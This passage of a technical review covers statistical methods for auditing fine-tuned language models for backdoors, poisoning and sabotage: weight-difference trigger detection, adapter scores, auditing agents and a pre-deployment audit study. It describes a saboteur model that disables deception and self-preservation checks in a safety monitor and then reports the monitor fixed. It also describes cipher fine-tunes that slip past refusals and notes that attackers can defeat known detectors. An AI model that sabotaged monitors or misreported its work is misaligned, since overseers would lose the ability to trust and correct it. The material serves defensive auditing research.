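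If the auditor tests the references on 10,000 prompts but the suspect on only 100, the ordinary single-case t-test flags about 28 percent of clean suspects at a nominal 5 percent threshold. The deviation score corrects for this because ε² is the suspect's own measurement variance. If the mean is known to be 63 percent and τ² is known to be 4.77, a suspect that scores 69 percent gets a z of 2.7 when tested on 10,000 prompts, but only 1.2 when tested on 100.

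The opposite mismatch makes the test too lenient. If the references answer 100 prompts each and the suspect answers 10,000, the t-test flags less than 1 percent of clean suspects, but it will also miss many tampered ones. The simplest solution is to give every model the same number of prompts and the same number of sampled answers per prompt.

All the models should also be given the same prompts. Easier prompts for the suspect would raise its score, just as a new scanner can change a person's measurements, and no formula for random error would correct that. Shared prompts also reduce noise, because an unusually hard selection lowers all the scores together. If any two models disagree on 20 percent of prompts, the remaining noise in each score is about 0.32 points with 10,000 prompts and 3.2 with 100.

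A third variance, the uncertainty of the prediction ŷ, matters when there are few references. Rutherford and colleagues include it in their deviation score instead of a separate measurement variance. In the running example, ŷ is the mean of five scores with a variance of 5, so its variance is 1. Adding 4.77, 0.21 for the suspect's measurement noise and 1 for ŷ gives 5.98. The square root is 2.45, the same as the denominator of the single-case t-test. The t-test therefore already includes all three variances, provided the suspect and the references have the same measurement noise.

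### Normal ranges for fine-tuned models

For a fine-tuned model, the known characteristics are the base model, adapter rank, learning rate, number of steps and training data, instead of age and scanner. The base model is most like the scanner, since changing it can shift every score by an amount that can be estimated only from references with the same base. The learning rate and number of steps are more like age, because their effects may follow a smooth curve. Training data is the hardest to include, because no single number describes it.

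Nobody seems to have measured normal ranges for fine-tunes in this way. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) proposes a clinical science of AI models and argues that this science needs normal ranges before it can diagnose anything, but the paper does not define any from data. Jeong acknowledges that the earlier experiments behind the paper compared four models and never established what was normal, and calls for testing large samples of models under standard conditions.

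The follow-up, *MTI* (Jeong, 2026), has data, but only from ten small models. It scores them on four behavioural traits and uses the same ten to set most of the cut-offs between categories. Jeong calls the cut-offs provisional and admits that the procedure is circular. Moving the cut-offs by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 would reclassify two or three models.

Jeong's scores also show how much the reference class matters for language models. On resilience, which measures how well performance holds up under stress, eight ordinary instruction-following models score between 0.92 and 0.97. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, scores 0.75. That is 11 standard deviations below the mean of the eight, and the single-case t-test gives a p-value of about 0.00002, though nothing suggests tampering. Adding DeepSeek-R1 to the references nearly quadruples their standard deviation,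 so an untuned base model that scores 0.54 is then fewer than 6 standard deviations below the mean instead of 23.

Five references allow at most three covariates, which is too few to adjust for all five parts of the recipe. With an intercept and five slopes to estimate, infinitely many equations would fit the five scores perfectly, and their predictions for a suspect with a new recipe could be very different.

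Adjusting for even two characteristics can fail if they vary together across the references. Suppose the references at 60, 62, 63, 64 and 66 percent had trained for 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 steps, with adapter ranks of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. The scores could rise because of the extra steps or because of the doublings in rank, and a straight line fits equally well either way. For a suspect with 3,000 steps and rank 128, the line based on steps predicts 63 percent and the line based on rank predicts 65.8. The suspect's 69 percent is therefore either 6 or 3.2 points above the expected score, and there is no way to tell which from these references.

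If their recipes were well spread, ten references would leave four degrees of freedom after adjustment for five numerical covariates, the same number that five matched references leave without adjustment. But this assumes that the covariates have straight-line effects, and the brain-imaging studies needed about 200 people to adjust for a few covariates with curved effects.

With so few references, the auditor instead has to compare the suspect with clean models trained using the same recipe. If none exist, the auditor can train new ones from the suspect's base model with the same adapter rank, learning rate and number of steps, changing the seed each time. This avoids the false alarms caused by the lower learning rate of some of Khilar's clean models, and the number of references then depends only on the available compute.

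The auditor should train the references on trusted data of the same kind as the suspect's, such as other legal questions for a legal model. If the auditor uses the original data supplied by the suspect's maker, any poisoned examples will plant the same backdoor in the references, and the suspect will look normal. With trusted data, a harmless difference between the two datasets could still cause a false alarm.

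The maker may also misreport the recipe or keep it secret. The auditor can read an adapter's rank from its file, but the learning rate and number of steps are harder to verify. If a setting is unknown, the auditor can give each reference a different value, drawn at random from the range that makers of similar models commonly use. The references will then vary more, so the test will have less power, but the auditor will not mistake an ordinary learning rate for evidence of tampering.

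## Controlled experiments: backdoors read from weights

An auditor can compare a suspect model with reference models weight by weight if they were all trained from the same base model. A backdoor that never shows on ordinary prompts must still have changed some of the weights, so the auditor can look for it without guessing the trigger. But ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights too, so the auditor needs a score that distinguishes a backdoor from ordinary fine-tuning. Researchers test such scores by planting backdoors themselves, so they know which models are clean and can count false alarms and misses.

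### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Khilar planted trigger phrases in language models of about 360 million parameters, using the capital-city questions described earlier. If training has taught a model to respond to a particular word, the matrices that process the word early in the network should have changed in ways that affect it more than other words. The method scores every token to find such a word.

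It first needs x(k), the vector that token k has become by the time it reaches a given layer. Khilar runs the base model, which the auditor already trusts, on five neutral sentence openings followed by the token, and averages the inputs to that layer. The method then multiplies x(k) by ΔW, the weight difference between the suspect and a clean reference, and takes the length of the result:

σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

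averaged over the matrices that read the layer's input. A large σ(k) means that, at this layer, the suspect processes the token very differently from the reference.

Ranking the tokens by σ alone is unreliable, because fine-tunes of one base model tend to change along the same directions. Across all tokens, the scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so about 61 percent of the variation in one model's scores was predictable from the other's. Khilar therefore gives every token its own normal range. Five clean fine-tunes form ten pairs, and each pair yields a σ(k) for the difference between two clean models. If μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of these ten values, then

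z(k) = [σ(k) − μ(k)] / s(k)

This z-score has the same form as z_CC in single-case research and is calculated separately for each of 49,152 tokens. For example, a common token that scores 10 in the suspect would get a z of only 0.5 if the clean pairs averaged 9.6 with a standard deviation of 0.8. A rare token that scores 4 would get a z of 10 if the clean pairs averaged 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The method repeats this at ten places in the early layers, keeps each token's highest z, and returns the top token made up of three or more letters. For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returns "ledger".

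Khilar scored three models with and without standardisation. The method identified part of the trigger in all three with standardisation and in none without it. Standardisation mattered less in earlier runs on the same base model, where the raw score was right for 11 of 12 backdoored models. On two other base models, the raw score was right for none of three backdoored models, while the standardised score was right for all three.

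Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before testing it on new trigger phrases, and it identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models. The training data also contained decoys, phrases that shared a word with the trigger but were paired with honest answers, so detecting that some phrase was special would not have been enough. If the 14 models were independent trials, the 95 percent lower confidence bound on the success rate would be 81 percent. However, they share only six trigger phrases, and counting phrases instead of models lowers the bound to 61 percent.

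The references did not have to match the suspect closely for the method to name the trigger. The method found all six triggers whether the clean references were trained on the same task as the suspect or an unrelated one. It also named the trigger in backdoored models trained at a quarter or twice the references' learning rate. This is plausible because naming a trigger only requires comparing tokens within one suspect, so a mismatch that raises all tokens' scores together has little effect.

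### Ten pairs from five models

Each model appears in four of the ten clean pairs, so the pairs' scores are not independent. Suppose that a pair's score for some token is the sum of two independent contributions, one from each model, each with variance τ². A pair's score then has variance 2τ². The mean over the ten pairs is twice the mean of the five models' contributions, so its variance is 4τ²/5. Ten independent pairs would give a variance of 2τ²/10, a quarter as large. The ten pairs therefore estimate the mean only as precisely as two and a half independent pairs would.

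The overlap also makes clean models look more alike than they are. Pairs that share a model tend to have similar scores, so the variance calculated from the ten scores is on average a third too small. If the contributions follow a normal distribution, the z of a clean suspect follows Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, multiplied by 1.45. The z of any given token would then exceed 3 about 5 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent under a normal distribution.

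This hardly matters for naming the trigger, because the trigger's z only has to be higher than the other tokens', but an auditor can't use a normal table to turn z into a p-value. The main danger in naming the trigger is a token whose ten clean scores happen to be very close together, which would give it an enormous z. Khilar guards against this by raising any s(k) below the 20th percentile to that percentile.

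### A different learning rate, and a single clean model

Khilar tests whether a model has any backdoor by comparing its highest z over all tokens and places with a threshold, the highest z from clean models that were not used for μ(k), s(k) or the reference. Every backdoored model in the study exceeded this threshold, but so did two of six clean models, the two trained at a quarter of the references' learning rate.

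The likely cause is the part of the weight change that all fine-tunes share. When the auditor subtracts one full-size fine-tune from another, the shared part largely cancels. If the suspect's change is only a quarter of the usual size, about three quarters of the shared part remains, and the differences between clean models contain no similar remainder. Khilar corrects for this by rescaling each model's weight change to the median size among clean models before subtracting. With rescaling, none of the six clean models crossed the threshold, and the test still caught every backdoored model in that run.

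Zero false alarms among six clean models is weak evidence of a low false-positive rate. If the true rate is r, six independent clean models all pass with probability (1 − r)⁶. This probability falls to 5 percent when r = 1 − 0.05^(1/6), so the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is 39 percent. For n clean models with no false alarms, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large. The bound is 14 percent for 20 clean models, and getting it below 5 percent requires at least 59.

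The bound assumes that none of the six models was used to set the threshold and that future clean suspects resemble them. Khilar introduced rescaling in response to the two false alarms, so the fact that those two models passed afterwards is not independent evidence that it works. With two false alarms in six, the 95 percent interval for the false-alarm rate is 4 to 78 percent, which overlaps heavily with the range for none in six. The better argument for rescaling is that it removes a known cause of the false alarms.

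On a third base model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the threshold comes from a single clean model, so on average it flags half of all clean models. The weakest backdoor on that base model scored 1.34 times the threshold, so a clean model that scored 35 percent higher would have set the threshold too high to detect it. A difference of this size is quite possible, because at one place in the network the highest z from one clean model was two to three times as high as from another.

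Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested a system that uses one reference to check whether a scientist trained a network as claimed. The verifier trains the network once, and a program learns from that run what normal gradients look like (a gradient gives the direction and size of a training step). They chose settings that rejected fewer than 5 percent of honest runs for each of two seeds, then applied the same settings to a third seed. The average rejection rates on that seed were 5.2, 6.7 and 9.6 percent for the three types of network.

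Most of the excess rejections came from one verifier per network type, whose reference run was atypical. Each type had nine verifiers, and each verifier checked 15 honest runs, so the three percentages correspond to 7, 9 and 13 rejections out of 135. A verifier with an atypical reference may therefore have rejected around half of its honest runs or more, while most of the others rejected hardly any. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using several reference runs. An auditor with only one clean reference faces the same risk, although their networks had at most about 500,000 parameters and their method needs training records, which are rarely published with a fine-tuned model.

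Khilar's test has other limits. It detects a trace that training left in the weights, which isn't necessarily what makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the weights the test reads to their original values, the backdoor still succeeded 97 percent of the time. The test also still ranked the trigger first in one model that had lost its backdoor in later training. All the main results come from models of at most half a billion parameters, trained on one artificial task. An attacker who knows the statistic can defeat the test.

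### The size of an adapter's changes

Rescaling discards the overall size of a model's weight change, which Lelle (2026) used as the evidence in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. The study's adapters classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack an AI system. A citation of a particular internet standard makes the poisoned adapters classify an attack as harmless.

An adapter for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 changes 196 matrices. For each one, Lelle calculates

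‖BA‖_F / √(rows × columns)

where ‖BA‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result is the typical change to a single weight in that matrix. The adapter's score is the standard deviation of these 196 numbers, so it is high when training changed some matrices much more than others. A computer can calculate it in under a second without running the model.

Lelle compared 4 clean adapters with 30 poisoned ones and summarised the result by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The poisoned adapter scored higher in all 120 pairs, so the AUC was 1. The table gives the scores in millionths, with the number of adapters in brackets.

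| Base model and adapter rank | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, rank 16 | 102.4 to 105.2 (4) | 106.2 to 111.9 (30) | 1.00 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, rank 8 | 77.5 to 81.3 (3) | 82.9 to 85.5 (3) | 1.00 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, rank 32 | 125.5 to 128.1 (3) | 130.4 to 134.3 (3) | 1.00 |
| 7 billion parameters, rank 16 | 57.8 to 63.2 (4) | 57.3 to 64.2 (19) | 0.65 |

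Poisoning raises the score in the first row. If it had no effect, any given score would rank all 30 poisoned adapters above all 4 clean ones only about once in 46,000 attempts, so chance is very unlikely to explain this perfect separation, even though Lelle tried 19 different scores.

A score can have an AUC of 1 and still leave an auditor with four reference adapters undecided about many of the poisoned ones. The gap between the highest clean score and the lowest poisoned score is 1 millionth, about a third of the range of the clean scores. (Lelle describes the gap as about ten times the clean spread, which doesn't fit the published figures.) The clean scores have a mean of 104.3 millionths and a sample standard deviation of about 1.3 millionths. With these four adapters as references, the single-case t-test gives the lowest-scoring poisoned adapter a two-sided p-value of 0.28. A typical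 poisoned adapter, 4.6 millionths above the clean mean, gets about 0.05.

Lelle instead flags every adapter that scores above the highest clean score. This flags all 30 poisoned adapters and none of the 4 clean ones, but the clean ones could not have been flagged, because their own scores set the threshold. So the bound for zero false alarms doesn't apply. On average, a threshold set by four clean models flags one in five new clean models.

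The threshold also fails when the rank changes. The rank-16 threshold of 105.2 flags all three clean adapters at rank 32 and misses all three poisoned ones at rank 8, because higher-rank adapters get higher scores whether or not they are poisoned. Within each rank, the score again separates poisoned from clean adapters perfectly. With only three of each, this would happen by chance one time in twenty at a given rank, but it happened at both new ranks, and the rank-16 results had already fixed the score and its direction. Using references of the same rank would avoid the mismatch.

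### Seeds at seven billion parameters

The failure on the 7-billion-parameter model is more serious because the clean adapters there had the same rank, data and number of steps as the poisoned ones. An AUC of 0.65 means the poisoned adapter scored higher than the clean one in 49 of 76 pairs. None of the other 18 scores reached an AUC of 0.70.

The seed affected the score more than the poisoning did. All the adapters with one seed scored between 57.3 and 60.0, and all those with another scored between 61.4 and 63.8, however many poisoned examples they had trained on. Poisoning raised the score by an average of 4.2 times the standard deviation of the clean adapters in the small model, but by about a quarter of a standard deviation in the large one. Lelle attributes the variation to the adapters' random starting weights, but the same seed also set the order of the data and the choice of examples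 to poison, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

Even with unlimited clean references, a one-sided 5 percent test would detect a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation only about 8 percent of the time, barely more than its false-positive rate. An auditor who knew the suspect's seed could train a clean twin with the same seed and compare the two, which would probably remove much of the variation. However, a maker hiding a backdoor has no reason to disclose the seed.

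One possible explanation is that larger models need smaller changes to learn a task, which leaves less for a score based on size to detect. Only one model of this size has been tested, though, so the failure could be specific to it. On Llama 3.2 1B, from another family of models, the score that had worked best on the small Qwen model failed again, with an AUC of 0.56. Four other scores, including the average size of the change, perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. This is weak evidence that those scores detect poisoning. Even if the two groups did not really differ, a score would separate six adapters perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. About two of the 19 scores would therefore do so by chance, and related scores tend to succeed together.

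### A threshold on changed answers

Lelle's second detector uses the adapters' answers. It puts each of 21 phrases in front of prompts that contain attacks and records how often the adapter calls the attack harmless. The score is the highest rate for any phrase minus the average rate. A clean adapter should be about equally hard to fool with any of the phrases, so if one works far better than the rest, it may be the trigger or something close to it.

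On the same 34 adapters, this score also had an AUC of 1. The AUC stayed at 1 when Lelle removed the exact trigger but kept five similar citations, because the poisoned adapters responded to almost any citation of that kind. When all six citations were removed, the AUC fell to 0.91 and the threshold caught 25 of the 30 poisoned adapters. The weight score caught the other five, which is an argument for using both. However, an auditor who flags an adapter when either score exceeds that score's highest value among the clean adapters will get more false alarms. With four clean adapters, each rule flags 20 percent of new clean ones on average, so the combination flags between 20 and 40 percent.

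Unlike the weight threshold, the threshold for this score carried over to other base models. Lelle set it at 0.025 on the small Qwen model. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the one clean adapter scored 0.016 and the six poisoned ones scored between 0.38 and 0.85. On Llama 3.2 1B, the clean adapter scored 0.012 and the three poisoned ones scored between 0.17 and 0.60. The threshold probably transfers because a change in answers has the same scale whatever the size of the weights.

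The wide gap is good evidence that the detector can find these backdoors on other models, but poor evidence about false alarms, because each of the two base models contributed only one clean adapter. With no false alarms on two clean adapters, the 95 percent upper bound on the false-positive rate is 78 percent.

Another of Lelle's experiments contains a false alarm, which Lelle doesn't comment on. A clean adapter on the original base model, used as a control for a different trigger, scored 0.031. The test set has 60 attack prompts, so one changed answer moves a phrase's rate by 0.017. A clean adapter therefore passes if its most effective phrase works on one prompt (a score of about 0.016) but fails if that phrase works on two (about 0.03). The experiment also used 45 phrases instead of 21, which tends to raise the maximum rate, so an auditor who enlarges the list of phrases has to score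 the references again with the new list.

The different trigger also showed how much the detector depends on its list of phrases. When no phrase on the list resembled the trigger, three poisoned adapters scored 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, and the clean one scored 0.029. The average rate over all phrases did somewhat better, but clearly exceeded its threshold for only two of the three poisoned adapters.

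### Larger collections of known models

TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA, gave several teams far more models to learn from. Its final report, by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that weight analysis works best on smaller models when reference sets are available, and much less well on large, complex ones. They warn that the effect of size is hard to isolate, because larger models also yield more measurements, so a classifier needs more examples, and because different architectures are not strictly comparable.

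One TrojAI team's reference set contained 120 to 288 models per competition round, each labeled clean or poisoned, and the team trained classifiers on their weights. Such a classifier learns the direction in which poisoning moves the weights, which an auditor can't learn from five reference models alone because all of them are clean.

The same team tested whether first subtracting one reference model's weights from every model improves detection. The AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.97 in a round on question answering and from 0.90 to 0.96 in a round on detecting objects in images. It rose slightly in a third round, did not improve in two others, and fell slightly in a sixth, where the method barely beat chance. As in Khilar's method, subtraction removes what the models have in common, but the classifier still needed the labelled collection to learn how clean and poisoned models differ.

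Weight-by-weight comparison also depends on a common starting point. In two networks trained from scratch, neurons that do the same job may end up in different positions, so subtracting the matrices compares unrelated neurons. For image classifiers trained from random weights, the team therefore sorted the weights in each matrix by size before comparing models. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one task and from 0.44 to 0.90 on another. For models that started from shared pretrained weights, sorting mostly reduced the AUC, in one case from 1.0 to 0.80, because the positions already matched and contained useful information.

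Even a large labelled collection of models covers only the training recipes used to make it. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested three detectors that had done well on a TrojAI benchmark. They trained new backdoored models more or less intensely than was usual in such benchmarks. In 12 of 18 combinations of detector, dataset and trigger type, both changes made the backdoors harder to detect. On one dataset, the detection rate of a classifier trained on weight statistics from 100 models fell from 100 percent to zero.

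A mismatch in training caused misses here, rather than the false alarms it caused on Khilar's clean models trained at a lower learning rate. The classifier failed on models whose weights had moved much further from the clean models' weights than those of the models in its training set. It was trained to separate two known groups and could not label a model as belonging to neither. A membership test on the size of the weight change would probably have flagged these models, but it would also have flagged clean models trained with the same intensity.

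### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Some backdoors cannot be detected by any test in this section, however many reference models the auditor has. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can plant such a backdoor in certain networks that learn from randomly generated features of the input. No efficient program can detect the backdoor, even with full access to the weights and the training data. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

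Any feasible test has power almost exactly equal to its false-positive rate, so a test that flags 5 percent of clean networks will flag about 5 percent of backdoored ones. A test that did better could tell the two kinds of network apart, which the theorem rules out. Khilar cites later proofs that extend undetectability to some pretrained image models and, for one class of deep networks, to auditors with unlimited computing power.

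All these results assume an attacker who constructs the weights or controls the random choices behind them. Someone who fine-tunes a language model on poisoned examples has less control. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors where the model learns which inputs are triggers only from the labels of its training examples. If training succeeds, anyone with as many labelled examples can recover the trigger rule by running the same procedure. Training therefore can't install a rule that no feasible procedure can learn from examples. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, every backdoor that worked for the attacker was also recoverable.

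This makes it unlikely that ordinary poisoned fine-tuning can hide a trigger as securely as cryptography hides a key, but it doesn't guarantee that an auditor will find the trigger. Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and it assumes the defender has inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers. An auditor with a suspect model and five clean references has no such examples.

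## Controlled experiments: differences read from outputs and activations

An auditor can also compare models by their answers or activations. How well this works depends mostly on whether the auditor knows what to look for.

### A known pattern and a hundred references

The cleanest use of a rank test on language models is in *Radioactive Feedback*, by Li and colleagues. It considers a company that sells grades for answers written by a customer's model, the student. The company's evaluator grades each answer from 0 to 100, and the customer trains the student to earn higher grades. To recognise such students later, the company has its evaluator add 5 points when an acceptable answer has a certain feature and subtract 5 when it has the opposite one. For example, the evaluator may prefer Python code with double quotes to code with single quotes, or solutions that end with "Therefore" to ones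 that end with "So". Four such preferences form a registered code.

To audit a student, the company sends it n prompts, each of which tests one feature, and calculates

T = (1/n) Σ qᵢ cᵢ φᵢ

Here qᵢ is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 if it is wrong. φᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on which side of the feature appears, or 0 if neither clearly does, and cᵢ is the registered sign for that feature. If 600 of 1,000 answers are correct and show one side or the other, and 340 of those show the preferred side, T is (340 − 260)/1,000, or 8 points on a scale of 100. The company ranks this score among the references' scores.

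Li and colleagues did this in two settings, one with an 8-billion-parameter student and one with a 30-billion-parameter student. Each setting had its own pool of 100 references, which had the same base model, data and training budget as the marked students. Fifty references learned from ordinary grades, and the other 50 learned from grades tilted towards decoy features, which the audit ignores. Every reference had its own seed, and none was a snapshot of another's training run, so each pool contains 100 separate models.

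The highest reference scored 1.15 points in one setting and 1.50 in the other, while the eight marked students scored between 6.6 and 8.3. Each marked student therefore got the smallest possible p-value, 1/101. The four marked students in each setting are stronger evidence together, because four clean students would take the top four of 104 places by chance about once in 4.6 million experiments.

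The references share a base model and training data, which does no harm if the suspect shares them too. A clean suspect that learned from ordinary grades is exchangeable with the 50 ordinary references, but not necessarily with the decoy half. In the worst case, the decoy models all score low, and the suspect outscores the 50 ordinary references by chance one time in 51. The test therefore guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 2 percent, rather than the nominal 1 percent.

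Li and colleagues held back no clean students from the same family to measure the false-alarm rate. They did test 40 clean models from other families, 20 in each setting, and flagged none, though one came close, scoring 1.00 against the threshold of 1.15. The result suggests that a different base model does not by itself cause false alarms. It gives little information about the exact rate, because 20 models exchangeable with the references would all score below the highest of 100 references in 83 percent of such experiments. The 40 models also had the same data and training recipe as the references, whereas a real customer would choose their own.

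The margin is wide only if the auditor knows the code. Reversing all four signs changes T to −T, and T averages zero over the six codes that differ from the original in two signs. An auditor who checked only accuracy would have found little, since the four-feature code changed average accuracy by at most about one percentage point. An auditor who suspected a hidden preference but didn't know the features would have to search for them, and Li and colleagues considered 32 candidate features for Python code alone.

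An auditor who does know the pattern may need fewer than 100 references. If the reference scores are roughly normal and centred near zero, their standard deviation is about half a point, and the marked students lie more than ten standard deviations away. In that case, a single-case t-test with five references would have caught all of them.

### Agents that look for anything suspicious

Most auditors have no registered code to test for. They can instead let an AI agent investigate the suspect model and judge how dangerous it seems. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes such an agent, built for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. The agent could read the customer's training data, question the original and fine-tuned models, run a benchmark of harmful requests and write code. It then gave the fine-tuned model a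 risk score from 0 to 10.

The test set had eight malicious fine-tunes and five benign ones. In one attack, the training data taught the model a cipher so that it would answer dangerous requests written in that cipher. The agent worked out the cipher from a few training examples, asked both models an encoded question about making a bomb, and decoded the fine-tuned model's harmful reply. The benign fine-tunes used two general instruction datasets, questions about proteins and disease, Kashmiri text, and insecure code written for teaching.

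Egler and colleagues audited each fine-tune 20 times with each set of tools. The table gives the share of the 160 audits of malicious fine-tunes that ended in a flag, at three false-positive rates.

| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.56 |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.76 |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.85 |
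| All tools except code | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.81 |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.81 |

The headline result is the 56.2 percent detection rate in the last row, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Each false-positive rate comes from 100 audits of benign fine-tunes, so 1 percent is a single false alarm. Allowing one false alarm instead of none raises detection from 6.2 to 56.2 percent. When the agent can't write code, it detects only 4.2 percent at the 1 percent false-positive rate, even though the two versions have nearly equal detection rates at 5 percent false positives and the same AUC. One or two benign audits with high risk scores could account for this difference, so the figures at 1 percent are fragile.

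The 100 audits also cover only five benign fine-tunes, each audited 20 times. The repeats show how consistently the agent judges those five, but not how it would judge others. If the agent nearly always flagged a kind of fine-tune that made up a fifth of all benign ones, a random sample of five would include none of that kind about a third of the time. Egler and colleagues also chose the threshold using the same benign audits on which they counted false alarms.

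A flag on a benign fine-tune is not always clearly a mistake. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful or coherent. The agent gave the protein model high risk scores because it judged that the data taught false medical information. A test for unusual models and a test for malicious ones can give different results in cases like these, so the auditor has to decide in advance which to use.

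The first row is closest to the situation of an auditor who has a suspect model and a trusted model but no training data. In that row, the agent's detection rate was barely above its false-positive rate. When it had the training data, the agent could guess what an attack might look like and then test for it. An auditor who downloads a model from a public hub often doesn't have that data.

Combining several audits of one model can help with the agent's inconsistency. Egler and colleagues gave a second agent the results of ten audits and let it investigate further. With access to the training data and both models, it flagged 49.4 percent of malicious fine-tunes with no false alarms, while a single audit flagged 5.6 percent. Repeating audits doesn't increase the number of benign models tested, so the false-positive rate remains as uncertain as before.

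### When most flags are wrong

Even with a 1 percent false-positive rate, most flags can be wrong if few of the audited models are malicious. Suppose an auditor screens 100,000 fine-tunes, of which 1 in 1,000 is malicious, and the test catches half of the malicious ones. It flags 50 malicious models and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 1 in 20 flags is correct.

Reducing false positives would help far more than improving detection. Even if the test caught every malicious model, only about 1 flag in 11 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct at the original detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 2,000, and a rank test needs at least 1,999 references to reach a p-value that small.

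A two-sided t-test at the 5 percent level with five references does worse. If tampering shifted the score by two standard deviations, only about 1 flag in 170 would be correct at the same base rate.

Nobody knows what share of public fine-tunes is malicious, so these figures are only illustrations. The result also changes if the auditor already has a reason to suspect the model. If 1 in 10 suspected models is malicious, and the test detects 50 percent of malicious models and falsely flags 1 percent of benign ones, then 85 percent of its flags are correct.

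When only a small proportion of flagged models are malicious, a second test can raise that proportion. Suppose the auditor in the 1-in-1,000 example runs another test with the same error rates on every flagged model. If the two tests make mistakes independently, 71 percent of the models flagged by both are malicious. Independence is hard to achieve, because a clean model with an unusual training recipe may well fail both tests for the same reason.

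### Three saboteurs and two controls

Anthropic audits its new Claude models before release. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these audits would catch a model working against the company. The researchers trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, but did not train them to hide what they were doing. The two benign controls were the internal model itself and a version trained further on documents about the principles Claude should follow.

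An automated agent ran each model through various test scenarios, producing about 2,100 conversations from about 700 starting instructions. A human auditor then had two hours to review the results without knowing which models were which. In one conversation, a saboteur was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It changed the functions that check for deception and self-preservation so that they detected nothing, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

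The auditor identified all five models correctly and was more than 97 percent confident that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32. The conversations are better evidence than that calculation, since some contained plain acts of sabotage or statements of intent.

Two controls provide very little information about the false-positive rate, whose upper bound is 78 percent, as with Lelle's two clean adapters. The controls also weren't independent draws from a population of clean models, because one was a further fine-tune of the other. The auditor had some suspicion of both. The internal model had given a clearly misleading report while acting as a monitor, so a company that investigated every model with such a warning sign would have investigated at least this one.

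The choice of reference also mattered here. Both benign fine-tuned models misbehaved noticeably more often than Anthropic's released version of Claude. Comparing average misbehaviour scores with the released model's alone would have flagged all three saboteurs, but also both benign models. Only the most destructive saboteur had clearly higher averages than the benign models.

The automated summary missed the other two, even though the agent had nearly always recognised sabotage in individual conversations. Their worst conversations were hidden by averaging over thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour of other kinds. The human auditor found both by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

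### Why averages miss a trigger

A backdoor is harder to find than these saboteurs because it may never appear in the auditor's conversations at all. Suppose a fraction q of prompts contains the trigger and the auditor draws N prompts independently. Each prompt misses the trigger with probability 1 − q, so all of them miss it with probability

(1 − q)^N

If the trigger occurs in one prompt in 10,000, a battery of 10,000 prompts has a 37 percent chance of missing it. If it occurs in one in a million, that chance rises to 99 percent, and the auditor needs about three million prompts for a 95 percent chance of including it at least once. An attacker can make the trigger even rarer by choosing a phrase that ordinary users never type.

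An auditor who looks only at the average can miss a trigger even when the test prompts include it. In the running example, the t-test flags a model only if its pass rate is at least 6.8 points from the mean of 63 percent. Suppose a suspect model passes 63 percent of prompts without the trigger and fails every prompt with it. If a fraction q of the prompts contain the trigger, the model's average falls by 63q points, so q must exceed one in ten before the test flags the model. With one triggered prompt in 10,000, the average falls by less than a hundredth of a point.

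A score based on a model's worst conversations, or on its worst group of similar prompts, preserves evidence that averaging would dilute. Lelle's output-based detector uses this idea by comparing the most effective phrase with the average phrase. The auditor has to compute the same worst-case score for every reference model, and the score still depends on having a prompt that activates the backdoor or comes close.

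An auditor who knows what a backdoor is meant to do can search for its trigger by trying many phrases. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and trained a matched clean model for each configuration. For several kinds of backdoor, they added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and measured how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. Ranking the candidates by this frequency found the planted trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. However, they had put the planted trigger on the list, so the result shows that the score can recognise a trigger but not that an auditor would have thought to try it. Three methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one, but found other strings that made the model misbehave.

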